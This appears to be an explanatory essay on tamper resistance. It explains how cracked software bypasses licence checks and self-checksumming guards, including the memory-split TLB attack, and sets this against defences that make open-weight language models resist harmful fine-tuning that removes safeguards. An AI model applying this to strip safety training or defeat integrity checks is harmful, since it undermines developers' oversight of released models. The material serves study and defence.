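# Self-checking code and self-destructing models: can failure triggered by tampering survive an attacker who controls the machine?

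## Programs, devices and models built to fail when someone alters them

Tamper resistance is the branch of computer security that deals with unauthorised changes to a program or device, especially by the person who possesses it. *Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation*, a survey of software protection tools, states the usual aim, which is that an unauthorised modification should result in nonfunctional code. Designers cannot stop owners from editing a file on their own disk, so they try to make the edited file useless. Software companies have tried this since the early days of computer games. Makers of security hardware have tried it with devices that erase their secrets when opened, and since the early 2020s some machine-learning researchers have tried it with language models.

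### A licence check and an owner who wants it gone

Some programs ask for a registration number before they will run. *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) describes how such a program typically checks the number. It applies a function to the number the user types and compares the result with the same function of the correct number, using a long and deliberately obscure series of steps. The series ends in a single conditional branch, an instruction that sends the processor one way if the two results match and another way if they do not. Someone who replaces that instruction with one that always takes the "registered" path has a working copy without needing to understand the other steps. Chang and Atallah call the branch a single point of failure, and they blame the spread of cracked software partly on how easily people can find and change such a point with existing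 debugging and editing tools.

The attack takes little effort because the attacker owns the machine, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) treats this situation, called the hostile host, as the field's standard threat model. A malicious and intelligent user controls the system, so the protected program cannot rely on any other software there, including the operating system, and against a really determined adversary it cannot rely on the hardware either. The paper contrasts this with the hostile client problem, in which a trustworthy machine runs an untrustworthy program. That problem looks easier and has numerous solutions, such as the sandbox, a sealed-off area where the suspect program can do no damage.

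Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, call this sort of attacker the man-at-the-end, by analogy with the man-in-the-middle who eavesdrops on a connection. Although they work on the problem themselves, they regard it as fundamentally harder than the ones security researchers more commonly study, and as impossible to solve under very general circumstances, because the adversary can examine, probe and modify everything at will.

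The classic defense against a missing branch instruction is a checksum. A program in memory is a long row of numbers, and a checksum is another number computed from some stretch of that row. If the stretch is 12, 7 and 30, and the checksum is their sum, the developer records 49 beforehand. Changing the 7 to a 9 makes the sum 51, which no longer matches the recorded value. A plain sum misses some changes, such as swapping the 12 and the 7, so a careful designer picks a function that is unlikely to miss a change. A small routine inside the program can compute the checksum of another part of the program while it runs. In the registration example, the routine would cover the branch instruction, so a cracker who altered the branch would unknowingly change the checksum too.

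A program's tamper response is what it does after a check detects a change. Chang and Atallah describe a range of responses, from silently logging the event to making the software unusable, preferably through a delayed crash that is hard to trace back to the check. Falcarin and colleagues add that a program may repair itself, produce erroneous results, destroy objects in its environment, or contact the vendor over the network. In a subtler scheme that Wurster and colleagues report from earlier work, later parts of the program use the checksum itself in their calculations, so a wrong value causes mysterious failures much later. Delay matters because an immediate error message helps the attacker find the check.

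The checksum routine is also code on the same machine, controlled by the same owner. An attacker who has removed the licence check can try to remove the routine meant to detect that change.

### What a model is, and how further training changes it

Language models raise the same problem in an unfamiliar form because they contain very little ordinary code. A model is a fairly short program and an enormous table of numbers, called weights, and most of what it can do depends on the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments based on examples.

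Each adjustment goes as follows. A training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

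new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a number that the person doing the training chooses, and it scales the step.

In a toy model with a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², the best value of *w* is 3. At *w* = 0 the gradient is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it gradually closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1, the weight alternates between 0 and 6 forever. At any higher rate, each step takes the weight further from 3.

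Researchers picture training as movement over a loss landscape. Each possible setting of the weights is a location, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground there. The gradient is the slope at that location, and the curvature is how quickly the slope changes nearby. The toy landscape is a bowl, and a more sharply curved bowl would have required a smaller learning rate. Real models have billions of weights, too many to draw the surface, but slope and curvature still govern how fast training proceeds and whether it makes any progress.

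The loss landscape also depends on the examples. The same weights may sit at a low point for ordinary text and partway up a slope for harmful requests. If a developer could reshape the landscape for harmful requests around the released weights, without changing the one for ordinary text, further training on harmful requests would go badly while training on ordinary text would proceed as usual. Much of the work on tamper-resistant models is an attempt to do roughly this.

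Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller set of new examples. It is the ordinary way to adapt a model, and Bengio and colleagues mention under-resourced languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking among its uses. It is also the ordinary way to remove a model's safeguards. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a released model comply with harmful requests or regain dangerous knowledge. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

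An attacker can remove some safeguards without retraining the model. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank one, and Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Self-Destructing Models* that anyone with the code could remove it by deleting a few lines. The registration check has the same weakness. Safety training puts the safeguard into the weights, where there is no line to delete, but fine-tuning can undo it.

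*TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing such defences, applies to models the assumption that the attacker controls the machine. The attacker has full access to the weights and may use any modification strategy. Tampering counts as successful if the model complies with more unsafe prompts and keeps most of its general capabilities. A conventional safeguard tries to prevent the first outcome. A self-destructing model is designed on the assumption that the attacker will train it, and targets the second, so that the attacker ends up with a model that has learned the harmful task poorly or lost its general ability.

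### Why a developer cannot recall a released model

Some companies keep a model's weights private and let customers send requests to the model on the company's servers. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, study, modify and share them, and run the model on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most of these releases because the developers usually withhold the training code and data.

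Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but it doesn't remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a safer version, but users, especially attackers, may keep the old one.

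Restricting downloads to approved people may not help for long. Meta tried this with its first Llama model, but the weights leaked onto BitTorrent, as Henderson and colleagues recount. They conclude that designers should assume that model parameters will eventually become generally accessible, and should want a last layer of defence in the parameters themselves. The delay before similar capabilities appear in open models is also short. Edwards and Emberson, of the research organisation Epoch AI, found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

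Developers of ordinary software can protect it for a limited time or renew its protection, but the irrevocable release of a model removes both options. Chang and Atallah point out that many developers need protection only while they sell most copies of a new product. Falcarin and colleagues expect no protected program to survive unscathed for long, so they look to renewable protection, with new techniques to meet each advance by the attackers. A model that contains dangerous knowledge has no such sales period, though its importance may fade as better models appear. Its developer also cannot renew the protection on copies already in other people's hands, so any defence must be in the weights on the day of release.

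### Breaking one product and breaking a class

A cracker who finds the branch instruction in one program has broken only that program. He can give copies of the cracked version to millions of people, and the vendor may lose a lot of money, but he must start again on the next vendor's program because its branch is in a different place. A class-level bypass, by contrast, is a single method that defeats every defence built on the same assumption, with no need to analyse each one.

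In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. With the electronic locks found in hotels, an attacker may discover a design flaw that lets him make a card for every door. He can also turn the discovery into software and pass it to people who have no skill. Schneier compares the change to moving from burglaries, which strike scattered houses, to floods, which reach the whole neighbourhood or none of it. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, look for weak spots in a defence.

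In 2005, Wurster and colleagues demonstrated an attack on self-checking programs, here called the memory-split attack, in which the processor executes altered code while the program's checks read an unaltered copy. The attack code has to be written only once to defeat a whole class of checksumming defences. Defences for models also rest on assumptions, mostly about how an attacker will train the model, and an attack that violates one of these assumptions may work against more than one defence.

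### Four positions, and a more modest claim

Chang and Atallah think that self-checks are enough in practice if a program contains many of them and they check one another, because the attacker then has no single point to remove. Wurster and colleagues hold that on a vulnerable processor an attacker who controls the machine can defeat all the checksums together, however many there are and however they are arranged, because he controls what each one reads.

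Others conclude that a defense can survive only in hardware the attacker does not control. A secure coprocessor, for instance, runs encrypted programs out of the owner's reach, and tamper-responsive hardware also erases its secrets when it detects an intrusion. The newest position is that self-destructing models, which are trained to collapse when someone alters them, avoid the problem entirely because they have no check to remove and the failure is a property of the weights the attacker needs.

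Some defenders claim only to make tampering harder. Chang and Atallah grant that a cracker with enough time will succeed, if only by rewriting the software from scratch, and they want to "raise the bar". Henderson and colleagues aim to increase the data and computing power an attacker needs, ideally until starting from scratch is the better option. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

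*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presents a method that suppresses chosen knowledge during a model's original training but does not make the model self-destruct. The paper reports its result as the amount of fine-tuning text needed to undo the suppression. In a model with a billion parameters trained to suppress medical text, matching an unfiltered model's performance on such text took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did for a model whose developers had only filtered the training data.

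A claim that a defence makes attacks harder is more difficult to refute than a claim that it makes them impossible, because one successful attack does not settle it. The answer also depends on how much work the attack took and who had to do it. A twentyfold increase in work is a serious obstacle if every attacker must repeat it for every model. With a class-level bypass, one capable person can do the work once and publish a method that works on all the models, leaving other attackers only the effort of running it.

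## The case for self-checking code: many checks that guard one another

Builders of self-checking programs used dozens of small checks that verified one another's code, because a cracker could remove a single checksum routine along with the licence check. They arranged the checks differently in each copy, so that a cracker who disabled them all in one copy could not reuse the work on another.

The protection consists entirely of ordinary code, and even its critics acknowledge the appeal of that. Wurster and colleagues note the promise that a program could verify itself independently of its environment, and that the tools that turn source code into a runnable program, such as a compiler or linker, could add the checks automatically. Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, point out that it needs no special hardware or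 server, so it works on phones and laptops that are often offline. The alternatives looked poor to a maker of consumer software in 2001. Chang and Atallah write that secure coprocessors might cost too much for home users and that smart cards could protect only small fragments of a program. Attackers could often bypass a dongle, a hardware key plugged into the computer, by altering the messages between it and the program.

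### A kernel that hides itself while it runs

*A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* treats Aucsmith's 1996 design, described in *Tamper Resistant Software*, as the seminal work of the field. Aucsmith sorts attackers by how much of the machine they control. Some attack over a network. Others get a malicious program, such as a virus, to run on the victim's machine, where the operating system still constrains it. The owner of the machine is the hardest to resist, and Aucsmith thought it impossible to stop the owner completely. He aimed to resist malicious programs, and owners up to the level of specialised hardware tools such as processor emulators. He judged this level of resistance adequate for applications of low to medium value, and for valuable ones whose user has no reason to cheat.

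His integrity verification kernel is a small piece of code that computes a digital signature of the program around it and compares the result with the correct value stored inside the kernel. The kernel has to contain a secret, such as a cryptographic key, because otherwise an attacker could replace it with code that always gives the expected answer. Most of the design is meant to hide that secret.

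The kernel consists of equal-sized cells, all encrypted except the first. Each cell's last instructions combine every cell in one half of the kernel's memory with a partner in the other half. They use XOR, an operation on bits that undoes itself when repeated. This turns a new cell into runnable code and scrambles the one that was readable before, and the processor then jumps to the new cell. Anyone who copies the kernel's memory at a given moment can read little of it. Each cell also adds its contents to a running hash (a number computed from data), so a later cell can test whether all the earlier ones ran correctly and in order. Aucsmith also cuts the kernel's tasks into pieces and interleaves them, so that an attacker cannot let one task finish while suppressing another.

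Aucsmith did not expect a kernel to withstand attack alone. Each program's kernel checks its own program and then calls a kernel in a separate monitoring program. That kernel checks the monitor and calls a second kernel there, which repeats the check and calls the program's kernel back. Every protected program on the machine relies on the same monitor, so Aucsmith argues that an attacker must compromise all of them to tamper with one.

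The installer also builds a different kernel on every machine, with its own keys and code patterns, which Aucsmith thought would make class attacks very unlikely. This reasoning is good for a virus, whose author has never seen the machines it must work on, but weaker for an owner who cracks his own copy and passes it on, since the recipients run the copy he has altered. Aucsmith did not claim to have proved the design secure, and wrote that its true resistance "can only be judged empirically".

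### Guards that check and guards that repair

Chang and Atallah objected that decrypting code before each use and re-encrypting it afterward scales badly with the amount of code protected. They instead split the protection into guards of a few dozen bytes each, scattered through the program.

Their sample guard applies the checksum to the frame pointer, a slot in the processor that holds the address of the current routine's data. The guard subtracts the correct checksum from this address, then adds the words of the guarded code to it one at a time. If the code is intact, the additions cancel the subtraction. If someone has altered the code, the address is wrong, and the program looks for its data in the wrong place. Because the guard never compares the checksum with the correct one, it contains no pass-or-fail branch for a cracker to replace.

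Guards can also repair code by overwriting it with a clean copy from elsewhere in the program shortly before it runs, so the program behaves as if the cracker had never changed it. This works only if the program always reaches the guard before the code that the guard repairs. In an example with five guards, one restores a sensitive region, two others later checksum that region, and a fourth repairs one of those two before that guard runs.

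Such an arrangement forms a graph, with an arrow from each guard to whatever it protects. If the arrows form a simple chain, no guard protects the first one, so a cracker can start there and work along the chain. In a cycle, every guard has another protecting it. Chang and Atallah recommend adding arrows until a path leads from every guard to every other. The patent on the method, *Guards for application in software tamperproofing*, likewise claims an arrangement in which at least one other guard verifies each guard. The cracker then has to disable all the guards at the same time, and Chang and Atallah estimate that the effort grows in proportion to their number. This is a fairly modest claim, since it means that fifty guards would take about fifty times as much effort to disable as one.

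A programmer could hardly maintain such a network by hand, because every change to the code would change the checksums. Chang and Atallah built a tool that takes a finished Windows program and a script describing the graph, inserts guards from varied templates, and then fills in the correct checksums. One program they show has 307 guards. The tool uses a random number each time it installs guards, so two copies of a product can have their guards in different places, and a patch made for one may not work on the other.

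### Overlapping intervals that all hash to zero

A cycle of guards is also difficult for the developer to build. If each guard contains the correct checksum of the next, writing that checksum into a guard changes the guard's own code. This changes the checksum that the previous guard must contain, and so on around the cycle without end. Chang and Atallah report that they solved this problem, but they omit the solution for lack of space.

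Horne, Matheson, Sheehan and Tarjan offer a solution to this circular dependence in *Dynamic Self-Checking Techniques for Improved Tamper Resistance* (2002). Qiu and colleagues explain that "dynamic" means the guards, called testers, inspect the program's memory repeatedly while it runs, whereas a static check inspects the file once, usually at the start, and misses anything a debugger changes later. The developer scatters testers through the program and reserves spare words, called correctors, among its instructions. He then marks out overlapping intervals of code, each containing a corrector, and gives each tester an interval to hash. Finally, he sets the correctors so that every interval hashes to the same known value, such as zero. No tester has to contain the checksum of its interval, so the checksums no longer depend on one another.

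For example, a hash of the four code words 5, 12, 7 and 9 starts at 0. For each word, the checker adds the word to the running value, multiplies the sum by 3, and keeps the remainder after division by the prime 17.

| Word | Running value plus word | Times 3 | Remainder (new running value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 27 | 81 | 13 |
| 7 | 20 | 60 | 9 |
| 9 | 18 | 54 | 3 |

The developer now needs a fifth word, the corrector, to bring the hash to zero. That word is 14, because 3 + 14 = 17, and 17 × 3 leaves no remainder when divided by 17. If a cracker changes the 12 to 13, the running values become 15, 16, 1 and 13, and the final result after the corrector is 13 instead of 0. Swapping the 12 and the 7 gives a final result of 2, although it would leave a plain sum unchanged.

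When each word is a number from 0 to 16, this hash detects every change to a single word but misses some pairs of changes. An attacker who knows the rule can change the 12 to 13, replace the corrector 14 with 4, and still get zero. Self-checking therefore depends on the attacker not knowing where the testers are, which intervals they cover and which words are correctors.

Now suppose that a program occupies five consecutive stretches of memory and contains three guards:

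- Stretch 1 holds guard A.
- Stretch 2 holds the licence check.
- Stretch 3 holds guard B.
- Stretch 4 holds the code that uses the result of the licence check.
- Stretch 5 holds guard C.

Guard A hashes stretches 2 to 4, guard B hashes 4 and 5, and guard C hashes 1 and 2. The developer can put a corrector for guard A in stretch 3, one for guard B in stretch 5 and one for guard C in stretch 1. Each corrector is in a stretch that only one guard hashes, so he can set them in any order.

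| What the cracker has altered so far | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence check | fails | passes | fails |
| The licence check and guard A | removed | passes | fails |
| The licence check and guards A and C | removed | fails | removed |
| The licence check and all three guards | removed | removed | removed |

Guard B does not cover the licence check, and it fails only because the cracker removed guard C. If he had removed guard B first, guard A would have failed. He gets a working program only in the last row, when no guard remains.

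An attacker can reach that row if he finds every tester, so Horne and colleagues put much of their effort into hiding them. They vary the testers' instructions so that a search for one pattern will not find them all, and they assign intervals at random so that a tester's position does not reveal what it covers. They also keep the response to tampering separate from the testers. The scheme also stores no checksums, so an attacker cannot search for suspicious constants.

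### What the checks cost

Chang and Atallah measured the overhead of randomly placed guards in three Windows programs. In one set of runs, each guard executed every time the program reached it, and in the other it executed only once.

| Program | Guards installed | Guards that ran | Slowdown, working every time | Slowdown, working once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a file compressor | 25 | 13 | 21.7% | 4.1% |
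| disasm, a disassembler | 70 | 50 | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| avi2mpg, a video converter | 136 | 12 | 5.7% | 0.7% |

The low figures in the last column support their view that guards add little overhead, but each guard in this test covered only 80 bytes of code. A guard that runs only once also cannot detect a change made later in the run. In the video converter, 124 of the 136 guards never ran, so they did not protect that session. Between 25 and 144 guards fitted into each program without making the file larger.

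Fuller protection slows programs more. Ahmadvand, Below and colleagues (2019), in *VirtSC*, measured an average slowdown of 43 per cent across about 25 programs when guards covered each program in full. They consider this tolerable for programs that do not use the processor heavily, or where the guards cover only a sensitive part such as licence checking.

They also describe a conflict between hiding guards and keeping them working. An attacker can find guards by matching patterns unless the code is obfuscated, which means rewritten so that it is hard to understand. But obfuscating a program after the guards are in place changes the code they checksum, so the stored values are no longer correct. Ahmadvand and colleagues avoid this problem by first translating the program into an instruction set created for it, which an interpreter runs, and then adding guards that hash the translated program.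 The translation slowed the programs heavily, on top of the slowdown from the guards.

### A lower bound on the attacker's work

Guards will not stop a determined cracker for long if the effort needed to defeat them grows only in proportion to their number. In *A Graph Game Model for Software Tamper Protection* (2007), Dedić, Jakubowski and Venkatesan tried to show that arranging the guards better could make that effort grow much faster.

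In this model, a program is a graph of *n* fragments of code, with lines between fragments that can follow each other. The developer copies the licence check into many fragments and adds a large number of tampering checks, each tied to *s* fragments chosen at random. A check fails only if the attacker has tampered with all *s* of its fragments, and the program crashes only after a set number of checks have failed. To build such a check, the developer can subtract the correct hash of each fragment from its computed hash and multiply the *s* differences together. The difference for an intact fragment is zero, so one intact fragment makes the whole product zero. The developer builds in this tolerance because a program that crashed at the first change would show the attacker exactly where he had gone wrong.

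The attack then becomes a game in which the program moves to a random neighbouring fragment at each step, and the attacker either leaves the fragment alone or tampers with it. He must tamper with every copy of the licence check that he meets. He may restart the program. He may also name a set of *s* fragments, which disables a check if the set matches that check exactly. He wins if the program runs for a required number of steps without crashing.

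Dedić and colleagues analyse a case in which every fragment contains the licence check, the program always detects tampering, and the program crashes only after half the checks have failed. If *s* is 10 and the attacker has tampered with 80 per cent of the fragments, the probability that a given check has failed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. When he has tampered with 95 per cent, it is about 60 per cent. The program therefore keeps running until he has tampered with roughly 93 per cent of the fragments, and he learns almost nothing from the crash. In a program of 1,000 fragments, about 930 could be responsible, and they make up more than 10²³ possible sets of ten.

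They estimate how much work two strategies would take. In the first, the attacker runs the program many times and counts how often each possible set of *s* fragments appears among those he had tampered with. This takes at least on the order of *n*ˢ work. In the second, he keeps only the fragments that he had tampered with before every crash and tries the possible sets among them. If he accepts a probability ε of success, this still takes at least about *n*ˢ × ε⁴. Accepting a one-in-ten chance would reduce the bound ten-thousandfold, which is little help against 10²³ possibilities.

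These bounds depend on five assumptions:

1. The program's execution resembles a random walk on the graph.
2. Code and variables look random to anyone who observes only a small area.
3. Tampering causes the corresponding checks to fail.
4. Enough failed checks crash the program.
5. An attacker cannot disable a check without identifying every place that starts it.

Dedić and colleagues call these assumptions simplified idealisations and hope that better tools will bring them closer to reality. Ordinary programs do not follow random paths when they run, so the developer would have to rewrite them heavily to make the first assumption nearly true. The calculation also covers only two strategies and only the moves that the game allows. Elsewhere in the paper, Dedić and colleagues mention that programs rarely load their own code as data and that an attacker can trap attempts to do so, but the game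 does not include this move.

### Finding the hidden checks

Qiu and colleagues challenge the assumption that the checks can stay hidden. Their method locates the checks, whereas the memory-split attack leaves them in place and makes them pass despite the tampering. The method relies on two things every self-check must do, however well it is disguised. The check must read code as data, or read the data from which the program will make code, and the result must affect what the program does next.

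The method assumes that the program checks itself without a server's help, and that the attacker can observe every instruction and every value in memory. Analysis software records one run of the program and notes which memory locations the processor executed. It works backwards through the record to find any data the program used to build that code, then works forwards from all these locations, marking every value that depends on them. If a marked value decides a jump, alters code that later runs, or reaches the program's output, the software reports a check.

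The method found every check in the programs that Qiu and colleagues wrote to test it. Some had 1, 4, 10 or 50 guards, and another had 50 checks spread over 100 layers of code that unpacked itself. Two more used the checksum as a decryption key or as a constant in an ordinary calculation, so neither contained a pass-or-fail comparison. Analysing the program with 50 guards took just under four minutes. The method raised no false alarms on seven open-source programs without checks.

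This is strong evidence that numbers and disguise alone will not hide a network of guards. Searching over sets of fragments is hopeless if the attacker sees only crashes, but an attacker who can follow the data through the whole run does not need that search. However, the evidence comes mostly from small programs that the researchers wrote themselves. Two vendors of commercial protection refused to give the researchers access to their tools, and one cited the risk of bad publicity. The researchers did find a check in one widely used internet communication application, where the checksum determined the address of the next routine to run.

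The method also covers only what happens during the recorded run, so it under-reported the stretches of code that some guards checked, and it would miss any guard that did not run, as most of those in the video converter did not. It does not disable the guards automatically either. In programs translated into an invented instruction set, one branch instruction in the interpreter may serve both the check and the rest of the program, so altering it breaks both. A cracker therefore still has work to do for each program, but the work is closer to the proportional effort that Chang and Atallah claimed than to the bound from the graph game.

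A program might defend itself by timing its own execution, which tends to be slower under an analyst's tools. Qiu and colleagues left timing-based defences to future work. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, develop one for a related purpose, to expose an attacker who replaces the checksum routine with an imitation. The program times the routine, which rewrites its own arithmetic instructions while running, depending on the data it has read. An imitation in ordinary code has to track all those changes, which is meant to slow it down. Their simplest version was still about 7.9 times slower than the imitation. A redesigned version took 467,000 processor clock ticks on average, while its imitation took 42.3 million, about 90 times as many.

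Morse and Kozsik used a proof-checking program to verify that security follows from their stated assumptions. One assumption is that the attacker cannot find and neutralise all the checks, which the work of Qiu and colleagues puts in doubt. Another concerns the clock, because an attacker who controls it can record the readings from an untampered run and replay them so that every timing test passes. The processor's own counter is good enough against an attacker confined to ordinary programs. But if the attacker controls the operating system, Morse and Kozsik require a time source outside the machine, so the program is no longer independent of its environment.

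## The case that whoever controls the machine defeats every such check

An attacker who controls the operating system can falsify the clock. He can also change what a program finds when it reads its own code, because every read depends on memory tables that the operating system maintains. In 2005 Wurster and colleagues did this in the memory-split attack, in which every guard keeps running and computes the correct checksum even though the attacker has changed the code.

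### The assumption that programs read the code they run

Self-checking rests on an assumption so natural that its designers left it unstated. Wurster and colleagues write it as an equation about any memory address *x*:

D(*x*) = I(*x*)

Let D(*x*) be the bits a program gets when it reads address *x* as data, and I(*x*) the bits, of the same length, that the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from *x*. A guard reads code as data, so it computes its checksum from D(*x*), while the processor executes I(*x*). If the two differ, the guard is not verifying the code that runs.

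On an ordinary computer, a program that reads its own code sees the same values that the processor executes. Aucsmith's kernel, the guards of Chang and Atallah, and the testers of Horne and colleagues all depend on this. In the earlier hashing example, the code words 5, 12, 7 and 9 and the corrector 14 hashed to zero, and changing the 12 to 13 made the hash nonzero. Now suppose an attacker arranges for the second word's address to return 12 when any routine reads it but 13 when the processor executes it. The tester still reads 5, 12, 7, 9 and 14, and still gets zero. The attacker can therefore run the altered instruction without knowing how the hash works or which word is the corrector.

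### One address, two physical pages

Such an address is possible because a running program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into the physical addresses of the memory chips. The operating system divides the program's virtual memory into pages of a fixed size and puts each page in a frame, a slot of the same size in physical memory. A page table records which frame holds which page.

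If a page held 1,000 bytes, for instance, virtual address 5,012 would be byte 12 of page 5. If the page table put page 5 in frame 90, the processor would go to physical address 90,012. This lets many programs share the memory without keeping track of where their pages are. The operating system can also move a page to disk when the program isn't using it. When the program next tries to use that page, the processor signals a page fault, an interruption that gives control to the operating system to bring the page back and update the table.

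Looking up an address in the page table takes several memory accesses, which would be far too slow for every instruction, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small, fast store called a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. Most modern processors have two, one for fetching instructions and another for reading and writing data. With a single TLB, the translations for a huge table of data could push out those for the short loop of instructions working through it.

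Normally both stores take their translations from the same page table, so they agree. But the processor does not check that they agree. An operating system that can control what goes into each store can give them different frames for the same page:

| What happens at virtual address 5,012 | Translation store used | Frame | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processor executes the instruction there | Instruction TLB | 90 | Altered code |
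| A guard reads the bytes there | Data TLB | 91 | Original code |

In the earlier program with three guards, the cracker had to remove all three to get a working copy. Under this split, all three guards pass after he alters only the licence check.

The attack also defeats guards that repair code. Writing to memory also uses the data TLB, so a repair guard overwrites the clean copy in frame 91 with the same clean bytes, and the altered copy in frame 90 keeps running.

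### From the UltraSparc to most processors

The attacker keeps a copy of the original program, alters another copy, and runs the altered one under a modified kernel (the core of the operating system). This requires full administrative control of the machine, which the hostile-host model assumes he has.

Wurster and colleagues first built the attack on a workstation with Sun's UltraSparc processor, which was convenient because it lets the operating system load both translation stores. When a translation is missing, the processor interrupts the program and signals whether it needed the translation for an instruction or data. The researchers modified a Linux kernel to keep the altered version of each chosen page in one frame and the original in the next. When a data read of such a page needed a translation, the kernel added one to the frame number before loading the translation.

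The change added six assembly instructions, the elementary operations of a processor, which ran only when the data TLB lacked the translation. Later reads of the page ran at full speed. A follow-up paper, *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), put the total slowdown at less than 0.1 per cent. The guards slowed each of Chang and Atallah's three test programs by more than that.

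The researchers tested their kernel on a program with a representative checksumming routine and easily changed the program's behaviour without detection. The test was narrow and involved no commercial product, but the result may extend to other programs because the kernel code contains nothing specific to the one tested.

Most desktop computers of the time used x86 processors, which load their translation stores themselves, so the same method would not work on them. Wurster and colleagues instead used segments, an older way of dividing memory into blocks of varying size. The processor adds a segment's starting address to each address the program uses. It normally uses one segment for instructions and another for data, and most operating systems start both at the same address. A modified kernel can start them at different addresses, so that the same program address leads to altered code when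 the processor executes it and to the original code when a guard reads it.

A guard could try to get round this by addressing its reads through the code segment. The kernel prevents that by marking the segment as execute-only. An attempted read then interrupts the program, and the kernel supplies the original bytes. The first paper presents this version as successful on x86. The follow-up is more cautious and acknowledges that some components were not fully implemented, although PaX, an existing Linux security project, already manipulated segments in a similar way.

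The first paper judged three other processor families safe in practice: PowerPC, ARM and AMD64, the 64-bit successor to x86. None let the operating system load the translation stores directly or offered usable segments. The attacker needs to stop only the occasional data read while instructions run at full speed. These processors could forbid execution of a page, but that would stop every instruction instead of the data reads.

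The first paper appeared with an added note announcing a further attack that worked on the three families too, and the follow-up paper describes it. The modified kernel marks a chosen page as absent from memory, so a missing translation causes a page fault even though the page is there. The kernel then compares the address that caused the fault with the address of the current instruction. If they match, the processor was fetching the instruction, and the kernel supplies the altered frame. Otherwise the instruction was reading data, and the kernel supplies the original.

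After that instruction has run, the kernel marks the page absent again but leaves the new translation in the processor's store. The program can then use the page at full speed until the translation drops out of the store and the kernel has to repeat the procedure. An instruction that reads from its own page would fill both stores at once, and a guard may well checksum the page it sits on. The kernel therefore first runs a do-nothing instruction from the page, which fills only the instruction store.

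Van Oorschot and colleagues conclude in the follow-up that the attack works on most modern general-purpose processors. They had implemented only the UltraSparc version and part of the version that uses x86 segments. They judged the other versions from the processors' published designs and reported that these "appear equally valid". Their reasoning is strong because the attack uses features that the processors need for ordinary memory management, but it is weaker evidence than a working program on each processor. They named one exception, the MIPS processor, which does not distinguish between reading code and reading data.

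### Why more guards do not help

Chang and Atallah expected each added guard to make the attacker's work harder. In the memory-split attack, defeating fifty guards takes no more effort than defeating one, because the attacker doesn't disable any of them. He doesn't need to know how many there are, which code they cover, or whether they form a chain or a cycle. The same kernel code works against every program on that type of system that relies on checksums of its own code. To save the original code for the guards to read, he only has to copy the program file.

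Dedić and colleagues' lower bound does not apply either, because it assumes that tampering makes the corresponding checks fail. Under the split, no check fails, no matter how many fragments the attacker alters.

Hiding the guards better does not restore the protection. Some designers had proposed disguising how a guard calculates the address it reads. Van Oorschot and colleagues reply that this does not help, because the processor separates data reads from instruction fetches after the program has worked out the address. Chang and Atallah had suggested mixing data in among the instructions, but this fails for a similar reason, since the processor still treats each access as either a data read or an instruction fetch.

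The program also has little chance of detecting the attack. It cannot inspect its own page tables or the kernel's code, since the processor reserves both for the operating system. It might detect a side effect of a particular version of the attack, such as a slight change in the kernel's behaviour. Wurster and colleagues expect such detection to lead to an arms race that favours the attacker, who can change his kernel much faster than a vendor can update software already on its customers' machines.

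But the attack defeats only the checks. The attacker still has to find the instruction he wants to change, which may take time for each program if the vendor has hidden the licence check well. The altered program also works only under the altered operating system, so an attacker who wants to share it must persuade each recipient to replace part of their operating system too. If he removed every guard instead, he could give away a file that runs on any suitable computer.

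The cracker may be able to avoid that second drawback. Van Oorschot and colleagues see no reason why the modified kernel could not record the location of every instruction that reads code. This record would show where the guards that ran are located, and the cracker could then remove them in the conventional way. Van Oorschot and colleagues did not build this version, and it would again require the cracker to do some work for each program.

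### Programs that notice the split

A defender can use the split against the attacker by having the program change its own instructions. Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger proposed this in *Strengthening software self-checksumming via self-modifying code* (2005), only months after the attack appeared.

Suppose an address holds an instruction that sets a counter to 1. The program overwrites it with one that sets the counter to 2, then executes whatever is at that address. Normally, the counter becomes 2. Under the split, the new instruction goes into the copy that the guards read, but the processor executes the old one from the other copy, so the counter becomes 1. Executing the instruction reveals the split, whereas reading the address back would not, because the read would return the new instruction. The program can then treat the wrong counter as a sign of tampering, or use it in later calculations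 so that they go wrong.

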